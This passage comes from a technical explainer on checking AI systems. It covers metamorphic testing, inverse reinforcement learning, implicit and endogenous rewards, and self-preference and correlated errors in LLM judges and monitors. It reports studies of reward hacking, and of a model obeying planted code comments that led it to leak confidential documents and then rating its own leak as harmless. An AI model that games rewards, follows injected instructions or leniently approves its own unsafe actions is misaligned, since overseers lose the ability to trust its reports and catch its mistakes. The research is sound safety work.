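| The robot's camera has a narrower field of view | 36.9% |
| The room has different materials and lighting | 37.0% |

The average was 31.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best of six other testing methods. Choosing changes that differed as much as possible from the original run contributed about four percentage points.

Each violation is good evidence that a shorter route existed, because the robot took one under new lighting in a home with the same layout. The percentages are harder to interpret, because a robot searching an unfamiliar home may find the object sooner by luck. If new lighting led to a different search that was equally good on average, the second route would be shorter in about half of the cases, excluding ties. A rate of 37% therefore doesn't show that a model plans badly, although large differences like the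 one between 367 and 113 steps deserve attention.

Like LEGIBLE, the method misses consistent mistakes. A robot that makes the same detour through the kitchen in both runs takes the same number of steps each time, so it passes. The test also skips any pair in which the robot fails to find the object. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of steps is an incomplete measure, and that safety may matter more than efficiency in settings such as healthcare.

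### How many failures a relation misses

A separate check on the same runs can show how much a relation misses. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five models that control simulated robot arms from camera images and written instructions. They took runs in which the arm had completed its task and repeated them with a change. Rewording "pick the apple" as "grab the apple", dimming the light or adding an object well away from the apple should leave the arm's path almost unchanged. Moving the apple, or telling the arm not to pick it up, should alter the path. The simulator also checked whether the arm completed the task after the change, so all 9,320 pairs of runs had an independent verdict.

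They compared the paths at three levels of strictness. At the strictest level, a difference of 0.1 metres counted as a change of path:

| Threshold | Both checks found a problem | Only the task check did | Only the relation did | Task failures the relation missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,655 | 640 | 3,527 | 15% |
| 0.2 m | 2,519 | 1,776 | 1,991 | 41% |
| 0.3 m | 1,418 | 2,877 | 882 | 67% |

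At the middle setting, the relations missed about two in five task failures. An arm can follow almost the same path as before and still drop the apple. The relations also flagged many runs in which the arm completed its task. Two experts watched a sample of the flagged runs and found collisions and unsteady movements that the task check doesn't detect, so the two checks complement each other. But a different path isn't always worse, and Valle and colleagues call these violations only potential faults.

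The thresholds came partly from the robots. The researchers set them near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the differences they had measured in early tests, then adjusted them with the help of experts. If most pairs are supposed to follow the same path, thresholds at those percentiles will flag roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of them, however good or bad the robots are. The actual figures were 77%, 48% and 25%. Whether a difference of 0.2 metres matters depends on how much room the arm has and what it might hit.

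## Inferring an agent's goals from its own actions

LEGIBLE could expose weaknesses because programmers had written a reward for PAC-Man that didn't depend on the policy. For many tasks, nobody has written such a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recordings of a policy's actions and searches for a reward that would explain them.

The method requires an assumption about how an agent's actions relate to its reward, usually that the agent acts optimally or nearly so. Suppose the warehouse robot speeds past people in 300 of 1,000 passes. If the robot is optimal, speeding on those passes must yield at least as much of the inferred reward as slowing down would have. Every action the robot took then counts as right, because the reward was inferred to fit those actions.

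Most methods allow for some mistakes by assuming that the agent usually, but not always, takes the better action. For a choice between driving fast and driving slowly, a common form is:

P(fast) / P(slow) = exp( (Q(fast) − Q(slow)) / α )

Here Q is the value of each action, and α sets how often the agent errs. With α = 1, the robot's record gives these values:

| Fast passes in 1,000 | Inferred advantage of driving slowly |
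|---|---|
| 20 | 3.89 |
| 300 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 0 |
| 700 | −0.85 |

With 300 fast passes, the method still infers that slow driving is better and treats the fast passes as mistakes. It tolerates more speeding than the tolerant miner, which dropped the right rule at the fifty-first speeding pass, but its inference still depends on what the agent does in most passes. If the fast passes were exactly the ones in dim aisles, a method that distinguished dim aisles from bright ones would infer that speeding is right in dim aisles. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that people's mistakes are often systematic too, and that such mistakes mislead a method designed for only random ones.

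### One behaviour, several goals

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. The reward R describes what the agent wants. The planner p turns that reward into a policy, and includes all the agent's skill, biases and errors:

π = p(R)

An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both parts. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

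Suppose the robot drives fast both near people and in empty aisles. At least four combinations of planner and reward explain this. In each cell, the first number is the reward for driving fast and the second is the reward for driving slowly:

| Planner | Reward near people | Reward in empty aisles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | always fast |
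| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | always fast |
| Indifferent: drives fast whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | always fast |
| Rational, but fails to notice people | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | always fast |

Under the first explanation, the robot never makes a mistake. Under the second, it always does the worst possible thing, and under the third, nothing it does matters. An engineer would probably suspect the fourth, in which the robot should slow down near people but can't detect them. Only the fourth identifies speeding near people as the fault.

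The first explanation works for any agent. One simply gives a point to whatever the agent does in each situation s:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

This is a circular check written as a reward. The anti-rational explanation reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, which they call a no-free-lunch result. The proof needs only a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

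Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behavior is optimal, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve some other ambiguities. More observation doesn't resolve this one, because the agent might be irrational in every environment.

It also matters for a machine that must act on someone's behalf. A policy's regret is the difference between the reward it earns and the most any policy could earn. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

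Scientists face a similar problem when infinitely many curves fit the same data, and they usually choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether simplicity could pick out the right planner and reward. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a pair that fits can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
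2. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations each add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. Reversing the signs of any planner and its reward takes very little code, so a sensible goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
4. A sensible explanation of a human being is probably more complex, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes.

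The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. One is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to quantify this bias and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the third step is damaging even without the fourth, because a rule that can't distinguish a goal from its opposite is of little use. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

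People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs not learned from observation alone. These beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, are about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example would be "Nobody built this robot to endanger people", which rules out the first explanation in the table but can't be learned from watching the robot drive.

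### What else an observer may know

The best reply is that observers usually know more about an agent than how it behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. Once researchers specify how an agent might go wrong, far fewer reward functions are consistent with its behaviour.

Looking inside the agent can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. These goals are opposites, yet both explain the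 call. If Alice were a program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when they are good or when they are bad. One could also watch her play a hand in which she already knows Bob's cards.

This evidence still needs interpretation. A variable called "chance of winning" may not represent the chance of winning, and names help even less with a brain. The robot's engineer could give people reflective vests and see whether the robot slows down for them. If it does, poor detection is a good explanation, although a robot that wanted to endanger only people without vests would behave the same way. The engineer can safely dismiss this alternative because nobody would have built such a robot.

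The reply seems right for most engineering. The theorem shows that some outside information is necessary, but a little may be enough. When the purpose is to check a system, though, even a correct inference would show only what the robot pursues, and somebody would still have to decide whether the robot should pursue it.

### A reward in what training changed

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to any complete answer. Researchers have found two ways to derive a reward from these probabilities.

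The first compares the model with an earlier version of itself. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the formula for this implicit reward, which comes from work by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023:

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is usually the model before the training in question, and β is a positive constant. Suppose β is 0.1. If training raises an answer's probability from 1% to 4%, its reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. If another answer's probability falls from 30% to 20%, its reward is about −0.04. The first answer has the higher reward, although the model still gives the second one five times as often.

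The formula shows which answers the training encouraged. If training maximised a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and fully succeeded, the formula also recovers that reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. But it can't show whether the reward was good. If raters preferred long answers, the formula will assign length a positive implicit reward. It also doesn't detect flaws that training left unchanged. If the model flattered users with 40% probability both before and after training, the implicit reward for flattery is zero.

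### A reward in the model's own probabilities

The second way needs no earlier model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, which they call endogenous. Next-token training adjusts the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, to make the training text as likely as possible. This is the same problem as one form of inverse reinforcement learning, which fits Q-values to make an expert's recorded choices as likely as possible, so the logits can serve as Q-values.

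Li and colleagues then calculate a reward for each token. When they add up the rewards for a whole answer, most terms cancel, which leaves:

r(x, y) = α ln π(y | x) + V(x)

V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer to that prompt. The answer with the highest reward is therefore the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Treating the recovered reward as a measure of quality requires assuming that the training text came from a near-optimal expert. Li and colleagues assume this in their proofs. The early specification miners relied on a similar assumption, but for programs that people had already debugged. If a model gives a popular myth a probability of 60% and the truth 20%, then with α = 1 the myth's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof and concludes that the recovered reward captures the logical consistency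 of the data, but the proof shows only that the reward reflects what is likely in the data, which may not be consistent.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could recover the true reward, even with complete knowledge of the expert's policy. They guarantee instead that the endogenous reward will rank answers much as the expert would, provided the model's probabilities are close to the expert's. This includes answers that repeat a myth the expert believes.

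The method still did well on a benchmark that involves picking the better of two answers. The endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 70.2% of the time on average. The best of four separately trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best of three other methods that needed no extra training scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward was right on 91.2% of safety questions, but only 56.7% of maths questions and 53.2% of code questions. On the hardest pairs it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. The model had already been trained to follow instructions, so its probabilities partly reflected its developers' earlier decisions about what makes a good answer.

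Training a maths model on its own endogenous reward raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to training on whole answers, which reduces the build-up of small errors as a model writes token by token. In one example, the original model failed to solve a problem and drifted into nonsense, while the trained one gave a short, clear solution. The improvement is real, since the benchmarks have known answers, but it can come from making better use of what the model has already learned.

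Li and colleagues also show that the improvement happens only once. Extracting a new reward from the improved model and training again would change nothing, because the model is already optimal for its own reward. They warn that a model might reward its own false or harmful answers if they match its learned patterns, and suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

### What happens when a model maximises its own probability

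A model can earn more endogenous reward without learning anything. Suppose it gives three possible next words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the reward for each is the logarithm of its probability. If the model chooses words at these rates, its average reward is about −1.03. If it always chooses the first word, the average rises to ln 0.5, or about −0.69. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves that always choosing the likeliest word is the best strategy for a single step, and calls the resulting drift towards repetitive, formulaic writing "triviality bias".

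Wang and colleagues got better results than this suggests. Training a writing model on its own probabilities improved its scores on eight of nine sets of tasks but reduced the variety of its output. On open-ended questions, for example, its score rose from 73.7 to 79.0. They then added a bonus for words the model had learned to favour from training on good writing. The bonus contains the implicit reward formula, applied to one word at a time, and is smaller for more predictable words. With the bonus, the score on open-ended questions rose to 81.1.

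Wang and colleagues say their method needs no external supervision, but the good writing came from curated collections, and training also compared the model's answers with examples from those collections. The bonus works by adding information about what good writing looks like.

### Why implicit rewards misjudge reworded answers

Developers can also train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that turns the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. An implicit one calculates the score with the probability formula instead. Implicit reward models are usually less accurate on new answers, even when the language model, data and training objective are the same.

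Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This counts against one suggested explanation, that the implicit model has a harder task because it must make good answers more probable to score them highly, and so might have to learn to write them too. The researchers also trained implicit and explicit models to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit one, but couldn't produce any correct routes itself.

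Their explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on exact wording. Training raises the probability of the particular tokens in a preferred answer, which can lower the probability of a different word with the same meaning in the same position. An explicit model works from the internal representation, where answers with similar meanings tend to be close together, though it can inherit biases from that representation.

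To test this, the researchers trained both types of model to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both types ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned the opposite preference for the new wording.

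The difference was smaller with a large collection of ordinary conversations:

| Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row shows that implicit models aren't always worse, and Razin and colleagues don't fully explain why. Their experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

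An implicit reward is still an exact record of how training changed a model's probabilities. The 2% result shows how badly that record can represent what people meant by their preferences. The endogenous reward may well have the same weakness, because it also depends on the probabilities of particular words, and removing the earlier model from the formula didn't close the gap with explicit models.

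### Auditing a model by reconstructing its reward

Some researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to find out what goals a language model has learned in training. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained models to avoid toxic language, using a separate toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from pairs of answers, one from before this training and one from after. They assumed that the later answer was usually better.

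Many rewards fit such pairs, so Bou and colleagues estimated a range of them and narrowed it over five rounds of evidence. They tested the inferred rewards by retraining the original model with them. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off mid-sentence. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier did.

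This is good evidence that the method can describe what training rewarded, and the researchers could check it because they knew the true reward. It doesn't show that the training was right. If the training had made the model ruder, the same assumption would have produced a reward for rudeness, and a developer who trained on that reward would make the model even ruder.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) go further and try to separate the good parts of a reconstructed reward from the bad. They break the reward down into features, such as a preference for long answers, and look for those that contribute unusually heavily to the scores of answers already known to exploit it. These features detected such answers with over 90% precision. But somebody has to supply the known examples, because nothing in the reconstructed reward marks a preference for long answers as a flaw. The reconstruction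 also relies on differences between the earlier and later models, so it would miss a fault both share equally.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, by Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), takes the good examples from outside the model. Their method learns a reward that uses a small set of features to separate expert answers from the model's own. The reward can therefore penalize a habit that the model shows in every answer, provided the experts don't share the habit and one of the features measures it.

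## Judges built from the same model as the policy, and judges built from another

Developers can bring outside information into a learned reward by collecting expert answers. They can also train an explicit reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the policy.

The reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. The Bradley-Terry formula converts its scores s for two answers into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

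P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives a 73% probability that the rater chose A. The training penalty is −ln of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties.

Labels from outside the model correct only the errors they cover. Suppose a developer builds both the policy and the reward model from a language model that has learned the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. If none of the labelled pairs is about brains, the policy may repeat the myth and the reward model may score it highly, because both inherited it from the original model.

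A language model can also act as a judge without further training if it is prompted to choose the better of two answers. Such a judge relies on its prompt and on what it has already learned. The order of the answers can influence the verdict, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped and averaged the probabilities.

### What a reward model inherits

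*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and the others on Google's Gemma models, to see how much of the original model survives. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they had used this method on two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

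The new study used 54 such questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It focused on 263 words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was moderate. On average, the ten top-scoring words of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those of the Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

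Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities of the underlying language models, even those not yet trained to follow instructions. They also applied the implicit reward formula, treating Gemma as the earlier model and Llama as the later one, and gave little weight to tokens that neither model was likely to produce. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second from last.

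Published reward models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training on roughly 77,000 preference pairs. With another preference dataset, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the gap, but mitigating it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs or more.

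Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, still differed from both of the others even after training on 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

These experiments show that reward models trained on identical labels can keep measurable preferences from the models they were built from. They don't show that reward models inherit errors, because ranking freedom above love isn't a mistake. The experiments used one-word answers and retrained only small models, so a factual error might be easier or harder to remove. The method also finds only biases on which the original models differ, so it would have missed any bias that Llama and Gemma shared.

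### When a judge prefers its own answers

A judge that often picks its own answers may be right, because a strong model's answers are often better. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, separated justified choices from harmful ones using questions with known answers. Two models each read a long passage, chose one of four options and explained their choice. One of them then judged which response was better. Self-preference was harmful if the judge chose its own response when only the other was correct.

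DeepSeek-V3, the largest of their five models, had the better answer in 66% of comparisons but awarded itself 73%. The difference of seven points understates the problem, as a formula from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes clear:

bias = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − g)

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. The judge picks its own answer with probability g when it is better and h when it is worse. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 picked 95% of its better answers. It would have lost 3.3 points by rejecting the rest, so it must have gained 10.3 points by picking its own worse answers. That means it picked its own answer in about 30% of the comparisons where that answer was worse.

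The estimated bias varies widely with the size of the model. Chen and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with the combined verdict of three strong models. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters overstated its own win rate by 41.7 percentage points, but one with 14 billion overstated it by only 2.1. The largest Qwen model slightly underrated its own answers, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the combined verdict was 54.5%. A Llama judge gave them 50.0%, so comparing only the two judges would have wrongly suggested self-preference.

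Larger models therefore seem fairer overall, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that much of the self-preference of stronger models is justified, because their answers are better. But when a stronger model was wrong, it was more likely to prefer its own wrong answer. Mahbub and Feng found the same in their three larger models. These cases matter most when a model checks itself, because a check is useful only when the policy has made a mistake. Having judges reason at length before their verdict reduced their preference for their own wrong answers.

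Models differ in whether they favour their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other models had rated as almost equally good. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer whichever order the two appeared in, and subtracted the corresponding rate for pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.31. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no clear bias.

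Language models also supplied the measure of quality in both of these studies. People agreed with the models' combined verdict in 74 of 100 cases in Chen and colleagues' study, and with the models' equal-quality ratings in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases in Yang and colleagues' study. If all the strong models overrate the same kind of answer, that preference becomes part of the standard, so it isn't measured as bias.

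### Hiding who wrote the answer

If judges favour answers they recognise as their own, disguising those answers should reduce this bias. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer the ones that were wrong.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite its competitor's answer in its own style. The harmful preference rose, although giving both answers the same style should have lowered it again. They conclude that the judge was now choosing the answer it agreed with.

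This second cause is much harder to remove. A model that misunderstands a passage when answering a question is likely to misunderstand it again when judging the answer. Changing a few words can hide which model wrote the answer, but the judge still holds the belief that produced it. Mahbub and Feng argue that self-preference can't be removed completely, because a judge's decisions would have to be independent of what it believes to be correct. They suggest trying to keep judges from relying too heavily on those beliefs.

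### The same action in a different place

A judge can also change its verdict on an action depending on where the action appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for real software problems and rate them for correctness. In the baseline, the model rated the fix after the researchers pasted it into a new conversation. In the other two versions, the model rated the fix in the same reply where it wrote it, or in its next reply. The projects' own tests showed which fixes worked.

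The researchers measured the chance that a working fix received a higher rating than a failing one. It was 0.99 when the judge rated fixes in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next reply and 0.89 in the same reply. Ratings rose most for failing fixes, which are the ones a judge most needs to catch.

In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that told the model to do something unsafe. They kept the cases in which it obeyed, then asked it whether to approve the change. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the change when it appeared as the model's own earlier work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

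In a new conversation, the model's ratings usually varied by no more than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the code to the same model, to another model or to no one. The leniency came from the action's place in the conversation. Letting the model reason more had no consistent effect on the leniency.

This bias is easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated fixes written by GPT-5, its ratings separated good from bad with a score of 0.99, even in the two formats that had caused problems. A developer who tests a monitor on a prepared set of other models' actions could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will do on its own model's actions.

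Moving the action to a new conversation largely avoids the problem and takes little effort. But Khullar and colleagues tested fairly simple tasks, and it isn't clear how strong the effect would be over a long agent task. A new conversation also doesn't change what the model has learned, so a judge that shares the policy's false belief can still approve the mistake.

### What a second checker adds

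The obvious remedy is to use a different judge. How much this helps depends on whether the two judges make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose each of two checkers misses a flaw with probability p, and their misses have correlation r. The probability that both miss it is:

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the probability for unrelated checkers, and the second is what the correlation adds. Dividing by p gives the share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses:

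P(second misses | first misses) = p + r × (1 − p)

If each checker misses 10% of flaws, 1,000 flawed answers give these results:

| Correlation r | Missed by the first | Missed by both | Share of the first's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 37 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

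If two checkers each miss 10% of flaws and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second misses 55% of the flaws the first missed, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. More accurate checkers don't solve this if the correlation stays the same. If each missed only 1% of flaws, the second would still miss about half of those the first missed.

The same calculation applies to a policy and its judge. When the policy gets a question wrong, the judge's accuracy on such questions matters more than its general accuracy.

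### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating their output as correct whenever they agreed. Both ideas assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same inputs.

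Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on a million more and compared the results with those of a program that had already been tested several million times.

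The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when we would expect about 126 such tests if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the overlaps were much larger than the total suggests. One version from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of the same tests. Given how often each version failed, independent failures would have coincided on fewer than one of the million tests.

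About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This gives the same result in exact mathematics, but can fail in borderline cases because the program's precision is limited. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Another possibility is that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

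The experiment used short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and supporters of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused some critics of misrepresenting their work. They had claimed only that calculations that assume independent failures could overstate the benefit of extra versions, not that extra versions were useless. A later study by Hatton, described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), found that several versions can still give useful gains when their failures are related.

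### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting overlap in their errors, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

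| Collection | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate. In the Helm data, this agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher for models from the same company. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the policy's.

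These percentages can't be used as r in the formula above, because they leave out the questions that only one of the models got wrong. They also depend on the questions. As *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out, two models may agree because one wrong option is especially tempting. The reason for the agreement matters less for checking than for explaining it, because a judge that picks the same wrong option as the policy will approve the mistake either way.

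Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges, marking another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. The overstatement was often largest for models from the judge's own company.

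Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that takes accuracy into account, because two good models will often agree simply by being right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. Zero means no more agreement than independence would give. (The full measure uses the models' probabilities for each option, not only their final choices.)

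Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark written answers from other models without an answer key. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, where the right answers were known, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

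They also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy increased, even between models from different developers. The reason isn't clear, and all these models are now old. If the trend has continued, a developer who replaces a weak judge with a strong one may get fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will match the policy's.

Differences between models can also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, because the weaker model had more to teach it that it didn't already know.

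Adding more judges helps little if they all make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, though nobody could have identified it without the official answers. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't show which model is right. A majority-vote reward trains a model on its own most frequent answers, so its votes vary even less.

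### Choosing an auditor

A different judge can still help, if someone has tested it on the right mistakes. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, gave Qwen2.5-72B exam questions with a misleading hint added to each. The hint said that most people or leading experts favoured a wrong option, mentioned something irrelevant, or gave the user's own opinion. A second model, the auditor, then received the same question and hint together with Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. Each figure below comes from 200 questions:

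| Auditor | Most people | Experts | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

All five auditors came from companies other than Qwen's, but only GPT-4o clearly raised the average across the four kinds of hint. GLM-5 greatly improved the answers when the hint was the user's opinion, but made them much worse when the hint was the majority's view. The average fell well below the result with no auditor when Kimi-K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3 was the auditor.

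Kimi's result is the most surprising. On its own, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly even when told that most people favoured a wrong option, but it answered only 40.0% correctly after reading Qwen's reasoning. That reasoning apparently misled it, although Qwen alone had been right 83% of the time. An auditor built from a different model can lose its independence when it reads the argument it is supposed to check.

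The auditors that differed most from Qwen did not do best either. Wang and colleagues measured how differently the models responded to a set of test prompts. Kimi's responses differed most from those of the other models, while GPT-4o's were about as close to Qwen's as responses from models in the same family are to each other. The study doesn't settle whether an auditor from the same family would have done worse, because its only such auditor checked a much smaller Qwen model.

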